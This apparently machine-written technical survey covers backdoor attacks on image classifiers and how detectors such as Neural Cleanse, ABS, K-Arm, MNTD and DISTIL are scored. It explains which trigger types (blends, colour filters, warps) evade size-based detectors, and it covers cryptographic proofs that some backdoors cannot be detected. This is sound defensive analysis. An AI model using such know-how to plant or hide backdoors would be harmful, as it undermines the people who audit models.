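# Patch triggers as the standard test in backdoor benchmarks and detection competitions

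## Patch backdoors and how defences are scored

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. Many researchers call backdoors trojans, and the word appears in the names of two competitions: TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA has run in rounds over several years, and the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the usual trigger has been a patch, a small pattern that replaces the pixels in one region of the image. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists the reliance on simple visible patches among the habits that create "a false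 sense of security" about how well defences work.

### How a patch gets into a network

The first backdoor attack on neural networks used a patch trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads one already trained, and accepts it if it scores well on test images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but still gives wrong answers when the trainer wants it to.

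Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They stamped the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Training reduces the network's errors over the whole set, including the stamped copies. Only the patch reliably predicts the false label on those copies, since the rest of the image suggests its original class, so the network learns to associate the patch with the false label.

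A single formula describes the stamping:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $p$ holds the pattern, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. A patch trigger has $m = 1$ in one small region and $m = 0$ everywhere else. BackdoorBench is a public toolkit for running attacks against defences. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the toolkit's default BadNets trigger as a pure white 3×3 square in the lower right corner. The square covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image set.

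The first BadNets experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which a network trained on clean data reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, *i* and *j*, the researchers trained a network to classify images of *i* stamped with the trigger as *j*. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to classify at most 0.09% of stamped digits as *j*. In another version, the researchers trained the network to classify every stamped digit as the next digit up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Some filters in the first layer of these networks seemed to respond only to the trigger.

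Gu and colleagues ran a more realistic test with traffic signs. They used 8,612 photographs of US signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, to train networks to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs |
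|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |

They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

A sticker can cause errors even in a network that has no backdoor, so the backdoored network needs to be compared with the honest one. The yellow square cut the honest network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Gu and colleagues trained another network to give stickered signs a random wrong label, and its accuracy on them was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused nearly all of that drop.

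The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a user retrains the final layers of the poisoned US network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, a much weaker effect than before. The 25% drop reported in the abstract requires an extra step, in which the attacker multiplies the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy on stickered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the score of a network retrained from a clean US network on the same images, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

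### Triggers that are not patches

A backdoor trigger can be any change to an image that a network can learn to recognise, not just a patch, and attackers have tried many kinds.

The trigger most similar to the patch is the blended trigger, which *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced in the same year as BadNets. In the stamping formula, a blended trigger gives $m$ one low value over the entire image, so that, for example, a faint Hello Kitty covers the whole photograph. Chen and colleagues also gave a masked version of their formula that produces a patch-like accessory at one setting and a blend at another. The two triggers thus differ only in how many pixels the mask covers and how opaque it is. Adding 115 blended images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 80%, at a poisoning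 rate (the share of training examples that carry the trigger) of roughly 0.02%. Gu and colleagues had reported success on digits at a poisoning rate of 10%.

Colour filters do not fit the formula, because each pixel's new value depends on its old one and there is no fixed pattern to paste. TrojAI used Instagram-style filters, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) treats them as a harder case than the usual localised trigger because they alter every feature of the picture. A warp adds no content at all. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the image slightly along a smooth, fixed field of displacements. People asked to tell altered images from clean ones were wrong on 28% of images for the warp and 7.4% for patches.

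In all of these, the attacker reuses one fixed recipe. A sample-specific trigger instead changes from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, train an encoder network to hide the same short string in every image as faint noise that varies with the image.

Clean-label attacks poison only images whose labels are correct, because a stamped photograph of a dog labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks the data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that simply stamping correctly labelled images was ineffective. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed a 50% success rate, since a network can learn to recognise a bird without relying on the patch. They therefore distort each bird slightly before stamping it, which makes the bird harder for a network to classify than the patch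 is to learn, while a person would still accept the label.

That attack is clean-label and uses a patch, so these families overlap. A table in the 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench* by Wu, Chen and colleagues sorts 20 attacks along several axes. Seven have local triggers and thirteen have triggers that cover the image, and the table marks five attacks, from both groups, as clean-label. The axes are also debatable. Nguyen and Tran use one warping field for every image, yet *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) lists their attack under "dynamic" triggers, presumably because the same warp changes different pixels in different pictures.

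Backdoors also differ in which inputs the trigger works on. In an all-to-one backdoor, the BackdoorBench default, the trigger makes the model classify images of every class as a single target class. A class-conditional trigger, which can also be a patch, works only on images of one chosen source class.

### Three jobs that go by the name of defence

Backdoor defences have three main aims. Some aim to decide whether a given model has a backdoor. Others aim to find poisoned examples in a training set, or triggered inputs sent to a model in use. A third group aims to remove a backdoor while keeping the model useful, for example by deleting suspect neurons or training further on clean data.

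Defences differ in what the defender has to work with, as well as in their aims. Someone who filters a poisoned training set has images that contain the trigger, perhaps hundreds of them, and only has to notice it. Someone who inspects a finished model usually has its weights and a few clean images. Dunnett and colleagues give the defender the same materials in their tests of removal, with no triggered images.

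A defence's removal score can also hide failures of detection. BackdoorBench includes Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small patch that can force a model to predict one class, as a removal method, but it repairs a model only after deciding that the model is backdoored. Wu and colleagues found that this decision varied with the random seed. When Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor, the repair mostly removed it; otherwise the backdoor stayed. Averaging these runs makes the repair look mediocre, even though it works reasonably well when it is applied.

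### The scores

Removal has the most settled scores. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Many papers add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker's target is class 0. The tester stamps the 900 images that belong to other classes and gets these invented results:

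| | Backdoored model | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 1,000 | 930 | 910 |
| Stamped images classified as class 0, of 900 | 882 | 45 |
| Stamped images classified correctly, of 900 | 15 | 801 |

The repair lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 91% and ASR from 98% to 5%, and raises robust accuracy from under 2% to 89%. This is a good result. If robust accuracy had reached only 40%, the attacker would still have lost control of the output, but the model would still misclassify more than half of the images carrying the patch.

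The tester left out the 100 images of class 0 because the model should classify those as class 0 anyway. Turner and colleagues build this exclusion into their definition of ASR, $\Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}]$, where $T$ applies the trigger and $y$ is the true label. Without it, about 95 correct answers on class 0 would count as successful attacks, and the repaired model's ASR would be 14%. For attacks meant only to cause errors of any kind, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) instead defines the success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

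Methods for finding poisoned data are naturally scored by the share of poisoned examples they catch and the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Turner and colleagues, for example, hid 100 BadNets-style images in a training set of 50,000 and ranked every image by how badly a small classifier trained on clean data predicted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-ranked images were poisoned. Flagging those 300 would therefore catch about a fifth of the poisoned images, and about 14 in 15 flagged images would be clean. That is still about thirty times better than picking images at random, and 20 mislabelled pictures with the same mark in the corner are probably enough to expose an attack that depends on nobody inspecting the data.

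When the task is to decide whether a model is backdoored, each data point is a whole model. The detector gives each model a suspicion score, and detectors are usually judged by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Random guessing would give 50% on average. The AUROC needs no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. Acting on the scores does require one, and a cut-off of 0.5 here would miss one backdoored model and wrongly flag one clean model.

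When a benchmark has more than one kind of trigger, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of backdoored models of that kind. Suppose 80% of the backdoored models in a test have patch triggers and 20% have colour filters. A detector that ranks every patched model above every clean one, but does no better than chance at telling filtered models from clean ones, scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, which on a leaderboard looks like a strong detector with a few misses.

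*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on a separate set of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger, so guessing would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class, but only 55% and 45% for two Instagram filters and 65% for the warp. The exact values deserve little weight, because Cheng and colleagues were testing rivals to their own scanner and a five-point difference is only two models out of 40, but the fall from 88% is too large to explain this way. Accuracy was also only 53% for patches that worked on a single source class, so the trigger's appearance cannot be the whole explanation. It is therefore unclear how well a high score on one family of triggers predicts scores on others.

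## What backdoor detectors assume about the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch. Cheng and colleagues found that it detected patches well but performed close to chance on colour filters. A detector can hardly avoid some assumption of this kind, because an image can change in too many ways to try them all. Later detectors mostly kept the small patch, or replaced it with an assumption about the network's neurons or about the backdoors the defender already has examples of.

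### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, start from a property of all-to-one backdoors. If a trigger sends every image to class $t$, then nobody needs to change an image by more than the trigger to get the answer $t$. To reach a class that has no backdoor, the change must overpower everything in the image that shows its true class, and this should take many more pixels. Write $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for the smallest change that sends all images to class $i$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger. Then

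$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that always works. The right-hand one depends on Wang and colleagues' guess that the attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid notice.

To estimate $\delta$ for a class, the defender takes a set $X$ of clean images and searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, the same two ingredients as in the stamping formula:

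$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot p)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network $f$ classifies the stamped images as $y_t$. The L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, so it is higher for a larger or more opaque pattern. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps to lower the total. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the norm counts toward that total, and Wang and colleagues keep adjusting it so that the network still classifies more than 99% of the stamped images as $y_t$. They repeat the search for every class, which gives one mask norm per class.

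The last step is to look for an abnormally small norm. Suppose a ten-class network gives these invented norms: 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 67, 70 and 72. Their median is 61. Their distances from the median are 52, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The first class has an index of 52/(1.4826 × 6) ≈ 5.8. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an index above 2 and a norm below the median, so they would call this network backdoored.

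An opaque 3×3 square, the default patch in BackdoorBench, has a mask norm of exactly 9. If the attacker had instead blended a picture over the whole of a 32×32 image at 10% opacity, the mask would be 0.1 at each of 1,024 pixels, for a norm of about 102, which is larger than that of any clean class in the example. The search would probably find a mask with a smaller norm, perhaps 58 for the target class. The median would still be 61, the MAD would fall to 4.5, and the target class would score about 0.4. No class would score above 2, so the network would be classified as clean.

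The search formula can represent blended triggers, but the penalty on size rules them out. Colour filters and warps do not fit the formula.

The search can still succeed in such cases, because it only has to find some small pattern with the same effect as the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark, each covering 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In the digit network, the recovered mask was in the right corner and had a norm of 12, compared with 16 for the real trigger. In the two face networks, the mask was in a different place from the real trigger and much smaller. Its norm was 311 for the square, compared with 3,481 for the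 real trigger, and 574 for the watermark, compared with 3,598. These networks had evidently learned to respond to much less than the full trigger. Training with a whole-image trigger may sometimes also make a network respond to a small pattern, which could be why Neural Cleanse did somewhat better than chance on warps in Cheng and colleagues' test.

Wang and colleagues also tested how large a trigger their method could detect. On a network for 43 German traffic signs, the target class no longer stood out once the white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for a network that recognises 1,283 faces. With more classes, forcing all images into a clean class takes a larger pattern, so the trigger can be larger before it escapes detection. They also tried squares of random colours, triangles and checkerboards, and detected them all. These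 tests cover a good range of patches, but no triggers that change the whole image.

The method also assumes that most classes are clean. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoor, the norms of the infected classes were no longer outliers, even though the search had recovered every trigger. For class-conditional triggers, the defender has to run a separate search for each pair of classes. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit-recognition network, and it worked.

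A detector can miss even an ordinary patch if its optimisation finds a different pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%, depending on the random seed. Both patterns cause the network to classify images as aeroplanes, but only the rectangle is small enough to look suspicious. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same failure, including a recovered "trigger" that resembles an aeroplane.

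### ABS and K-Arm

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) uses the network's internal activations to guide its search for a trigger. Liu and colleagues reason that if one trigger sends every image to the target class, training has probably encoded the trigger's presence in one or a few neurons. Setting such a neuron to the right value should then produce the target class even when the image contains no trigger.

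ABS needs one clean image per class. It runs the network on each image and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's activation over a wide range, while holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and records how the output for each class changes. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and raising it to about 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2.

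Neurons that detect ordinary features can also raise a class's output. ABS therefore uses only the smallest rise a neuron causes in each class's output across all the images, and ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest values. A neuron that raises the outputs of two similar classes together, as one detecting a shared feature would, gets a low rank.

For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS then searches for a change to the input that activates the neuron without affecting the others in its layer. If the suspected trigger is a patch, the search uses a mask with a limit on its size. If it is a filter, each new pixel is a weighted mix of the old pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood. ABS then applies the recovered trigger to clean images that the search did not use and counts how many the model reclassifies as the target class.

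Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. The triggers they designed were five patches, two faint perturbations and two Instagram filters. The triggers recovered from the backdoored networks changed the classification of 77% to 100% of held-out images, and both filters reached at least 90%. The lowest rate, 77%, was for the bomb sticker in one of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks.

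Liu and colleagues also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse. Given the full training set, Neural Cleanse identified 60% to 78% of the patch and perturbation backdoors in the larger networks for photographs and traffic signs, but only 17% to 33% of the filter backdoors. The figures for ABS were all 97% or higher. The comparison favors ABS because its figures are average success rates of the recovered triggers, while those for Neural Cleanse are detection rates, and because most of the patches covered about 6% of the image, the size at which they found that Neural Cleanse starts to fail. The gap on filter backdoors is wide enough that ABS is probably still better at detecting them, at least when the filters are simple enough to fit the formula.

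Despite this flexibility, ABS makes a restrictive assumption about neurons. Liu and colleagues state that it may fail if several neurons must act together to produce the target class, or if the trigger works on only some classes. They tried three adaptive attacks that train the network to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still found all of these backdoors, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons rather than the top 10. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, relax the assumption by following chains of influential neurons through the layers. They flag a network when more than half of the inputs generated from such chains fall in one class. They report roughly double the detection performance of earlier methods on stealthy attacks, but still assume a single trigger and a single target class.

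K-Arm addresses a more practical problem, the time the search takes. A defender who allows for class-conditional triggers must consider $N$ searches for all-to-one backdoors and $N(N-1)$ for pairs of classes, or $N^2$ in total. A network with 23 classes therefore requires 529 searches, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI network of that size in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues had proposed stopping every search early and continuing only with the most promising classes, but early results can mislead. In one TrojAI network with 14 classes, the pattern for the true target was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a defender who kept only the five classes with the smallest patterns would have dropped it.

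Shen and colleagues base their solution on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible search corresponds to a machine. K-Arm runs every search for two rounds, then repeatedly picks one to continue, favouring those whose patterns have been shrinking fastest. The choice is partly random, so a search that starts slowly can still be picked. K-Arm stops when it finds a sufficiently small trigger or runs out of time.

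K-Arm runs the same search as Neural Cleanse but uses computing time more efficiently. In each round, it minimises the same quantity, classification loss plus a penalty on the mask's L1 norm. Shen and colleagues restrict themselves to triggers "with limited size" and declare filters out of scope, yet they report the best results on the TrojAI leaderboard at the time. They also show that the neuron assumption fails on an ordinary TrojAI network, where the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th in the ABS analysis, far outside the top ten.

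All these methods also assume that a clean network has no small patterns that force its output to one class, and this is often false. On some clean networks, ABS recovered a pattern resembling antlers that changed up to 80% of images to "deer". Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection and found an age classifier in which one small pattern moved 88% of test images into the 25–32 group. They could not tell whether anyone had tampered with the classifier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, calls such weaknesses natural trojans and traces them to shortcuts in the training data, such as an association between cows and grass.

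Shen and colleagues' detector, K-Arm, includes a test that separates some of these cases from real backdoors. If two road signs look alike, a small pattern will make the model mistake the first for the second, and another will make it mistake the second for the first. A class-conditional backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm also searches for a pattern in the reverse direction and discounts pairs for which small patterns work both ways. An attacker who planted backdoors in both directions would presumably defeat the test.

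*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) states that trigger-reconstruction methods assume a trigger that works on images of any class, and lists a small local trigger among their conditions. Jin and colleagues add that these methods commonly assume a static trigger.

### Learning from example models

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a network's weights, without searching for a trigger. A defender can compute summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as their mean, spread and largest values, and combine them into one list for the whole network. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier on lists from networks known to be clean or backdoored, and uses it to give any new network a suspicion score. The method runs no images through the network and makes no explicit assumption about the trigger's shape. Winning entries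 in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used weight statistics of this sort.

A backdoor could plausibly leave a trace in the weights, because a trigger has to override all the evidence for an image's true class, and a network may need unusually large weights to give one feature so much influence. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* looks for such weights in the final layer by comparing the weights that feed each class with those of the other classes in the same network. This method needs only the network being tested, whereas most weight analysis needs a collection of labelled example networks to establish what is normal, because weight statistics also vary with a network's architecture, task and random starting point.

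*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a related method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which also learns from example networks but reads their outputs instead of their weights. The defender trains many small stand-ins for the suspect network, called shadow models, some clean and some with backdoors. The defender then feeds the same set of inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and joins each model's outputs into one vector. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to distinguish the clean models' vectors from the backdoored models' vectors. Training adjusts the queries along with the meta-classifier, so the queries gradually become inputs on which clean and backdoored networks respond differently. To test a new network, the defender runs the finished queries through it and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier.

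*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) takes a similar approach, using a learned set of input patterns and a classifier that takes the network's responses to them as input. The reported AUROC is close to 100% on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, 96% on traffic signs and 94% on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When Shen and colleagues ran the method on TrojAI networks, however, K-Arm's accuracy was 27% higher.

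Results like these depend heavily on the training examples, as Jin and colleagues point out for all detectors that train an additional model. A classifier that has seen only patched networks has learned how they differ from clean ones, and networks with warp backdoors may not differ in the same way. The assumption about the trigger is now in the training set instead of the formula, which makes it easier to overlook. In MNTD, the defender tries to reduce the problem through jumbo learning, drawing the settings of each shadow model's backdoor at random from a wide range. This should help with triggers inside or near that range.

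Benchmarks routinely supply labelled example networks, but someone who downloads a single network from the internet has to make them by training many networks for the same task. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller networks when a reference set was available. On large networks, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant, and trigger inversion, though slower, was "arguably the most successful approach" of the programme.

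### Inversion without a small mask

Several groups still try to recover the trigger but no longer require it to cover few pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods fail on style changes because they restrict only the trigger's pixels. Their alternative, FeatureRE, restricts the trigger by its effect on the network's internal features. Two photographs put through the same filter may share few pixel values, but a backdoored network must represent them alike in some respect, since it gives both the same wrong answer. FeatureRE searches for an image transformation that produces this shared representation.

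The same group's UNICORN (2023) generalises the stamping formula. It first converts the image into another form with a reversible function $\phi$, applies the mask and pattern there, and converts the result back:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x)+m\cdot p\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. Other choices of $\phi$ make whole-image changes compact. Faint regular stripes, for example, alter nearly every pixel but only one or two numbers in a representation that describes the image as a sum of waves. UNICORN learns $\phi$ together with the mask and the pattern. It therefore assumes that the trigger is small in some representation, which is much weaker than assuming that it is small in pixels. *DISTIL*, a rival method from 2025, notes that the search over representations takes a lot of computing and that UNICORN relies on being able to separate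 backdoor activations from benign ones.

The earlier detector BTI-DBF splits a network's internal features into those it needs for clean images and the rest, then looks for the backdoor among the rest. In 2024, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that this works well only when the backdoor's features are very distinct from the benign ones. Their detector, BAN, also uses information from the weights, which it changes slightly in the direction that most increases the network's errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to activate the backdoor, so the errors concentrate in the target class, which a clean network doesn't have. In their own experiments, BAN's detection rate was about 10% higher on average than BTI-DBF's. BAN requires that a small change to the weights can activate the backdoor, but it doesn't specify what the trigger looks like.

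*DISTIL* replaces the mask with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. For each pair of a source and a target class, the suspect network's outputs steer every step towards pictures that the network assigns to the target and away from those that it assigns to the source. Once the network is at least 90% confident in the target class, *DISTIL* adds the finished picture to images of the source class and measures how far the network's confidence moves from source to target. It classifies the network as backdoored if the largest shift over all pairs exceeds a threshold. A trigger should produce a larger shift than a random picture of the target class because a trigger works when added to many different images.

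The paper's supplement gives results for backdoors that send each source class to its own target class, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where the backdoor made the model classify each digit as the next one up. This setting is hard for Neural Cleanse, which looks for one pattern that moves all classes to the same target.

| Attack | Usual form of the trigger | *DISTIL*'s accuracy |
|---|---|---|
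| BadNets | Patch | 90.8% |
| Input-aware | Pattern generated for each image | 89.6% |
| Blended | Faint fixed picture | 89.3% |
| SIG | Faint waves | 89.0% |
| LIRA | Faint learned noise | 86.9% |
| Label-consistent | Patch on correctly labelled images | 86.5% |
| SSBA | Noise hidden differently in each image | 84.6% |
| BPP | Small changes to colour values | 84.4% |
| WaNet | Warp | 82.0% |
| TrojanNN | Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 81.3% |

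In *DISTIL*'s results, the plain BadNets patch is the easiest trigger to detect and the warp is among the hardest, but the differences are small. The three patch attacks average 86%, and so do the six that spread one kind of change over the whole image (blended, SIG, LIRA, SSBA, BPP and WaNet). A patch attack has the lowest score. Neural Cleanse, however, lost between 23 and 43 points when Cheng and colleagues replaced an ordinary patch with a warp or a filter. The levels in the two sets of figures are not comparable, because they come from different networks and from researchers promoting their own methods. Still, *DISTIL*'s results do not show the steep drop that a small-patch assumption produces.

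*DISTIL* still assumes that one fixed picture, added to many images, can imitate the trigger. No single picture reproduces a warp exactly, which may explain the lower score. The full method is also slow because it examines pairs of classes. It averaged 14.4 hours per network in TrojAI's round 11, where networks had up to 130 classes, although a faster version took about 12 minutes. *DISTIL*'s AUROC on the TrojAI image rounds ranged from 78% to 85%.

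### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Each new detector replaces an assumption with a milder one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can work against every attacker, so every detector has to assume something about the attacker.

One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers a defender who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, an attacker can turn any classifier into a backdoored version such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two versions disagree, except with negligible probability. The attacker holds a secret key that lets them change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.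 "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means the probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

Their other main theorem concerns a defender who has everything, including the weights and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. For every efficient algorithm $A$ that inspects a model and answers 1 for "backdoored",

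$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ measures the size of the problem and negl is a negligible function. In the terms of the benchmarks, no efficient detector could score an AUROC noticeably above 50% on such models. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. It requires that certain problems about lattices, of the kind that underlie much recent cryptography, have no efficient solution. It also applies to a particular way of training, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that never change and only the output layer learns. The attacker tampers with nothing except the choice of those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a related result for simple networks with one random hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

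The stronger theorem does not cover image classifiers like those in TrojAI or BackdoorBench, because training adjusts all their layers. The weaker theorem does, but only against a defender who cannot see inside the model. It therefore applies to MNTD and Kolouri's method, which use only the suspect network's outputs, but not to Neural Cleanse, ABS, K-Arm, weight analysis or the newer inversion methods, which use the weights or other information from inside the network. Neither theorem shows that the backdoors people actually plant by poisoning a training set are hard to find, and the experiments with patches show that many are easy to find. The theorems also concern telling a backdoored model from a clean one, so they do not settle whether a defender could disable a backdoor without detecting it.

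If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector is reliable against all backdoors in all models, even if it scores well on a benchmark.

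## How often published defences were tested on patches

Every detector assumes something about the attacker, so its published scores depend on which attacks its designers chose to test. Abad and colleagues recorded those choices in a review of 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, covering defences of all kinds. They conclude that most evaluations use "simple, visible patch-based triggers". Their figures suggest that most researchers tested a patch attack, but not that most tested only patch attacks.

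### The count

Abad and colleagues collected the 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences, four on security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five on AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two from other venues, on the repair method Fine-Pruning and the detector STRIP, because later researchers often compare new defences with them. Of the 181 papers, 135 date from 2023 or later, even though the 2025 figures were incomplete, so a preference for old attacks in this sample cannot be due to early papers written when few other attacks existed.

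They read each paper by hand and recorded in a spreadsheet which attacks, poisoning rates, datasets, network architectures and rival defences it used. They also noted whether the paper included a test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor with it in mind, and what the defender was assumed to know beforehand, such as the trigger's size or location.

Most of the papers test a defence on three datasets, typically against one to five attacks, and compare it with five or six other defences. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks. Abad and colleagues date the newest of the five most common attacks to 2021, the same year as the newest of the five defences most often used for comparison.

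The paper shows the top five attacks in a bar chart but gives no counts in the text. It describes the spreadsheet as publicly available in its code repository, but according to a footnote in the November 2025 preprint, the code will be released only after acceptance. The written results therefore give a ranking, which is much less informative than the share of papers that used each attack, because BadNets could rank first with 60% of papers or with 95%.

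### Checking the review's claims

Some of the review's summary statements overstate its data. The introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but this is wrong, since the analysis found such tests in 58% of papers. The rate was about 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences, which is consistent with the overall figure because the sample has 133 AI papers and 48 security papers. The absence of such tests from about four papers in ten is still a real weakness. The 58% figure also doesn't measure how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences.

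The figure for datasets changes in a similar way. In the introduction, over 73% of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", two sets of small, simple images, but in the conclusion 73% "evaluate only on" them. The second version cannot be right if most papers use three datasets, as Abad and colleagues report. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), for example, used CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, so it fits the first description but not the second.

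The 2021 date for the newest common attack, SIG, also seems to be a mistake. Abad and colleagues cite *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* for it, but that paper describes a detector. The attack comes from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019). SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image and leaves the labels correct. The attacker can use a weak wave in the training images to avoid notice, and a stronger one later to make the attack more effective. With the right date, the list of popular attacks looks even older than Abad and colleagues thought, which supports their complaint about outdated tests.

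But SIG also counts against two of their other complaints. They say that researchers rarely consider clean-label attacks, yet SIG is a clean-label attack and is in the top five. It could still appear in only a small share of the papers, but we would need the missing counts to tell. At least two of the five most common attacks, SIG and Blended, also normally use whole-image triggers rather than patches.

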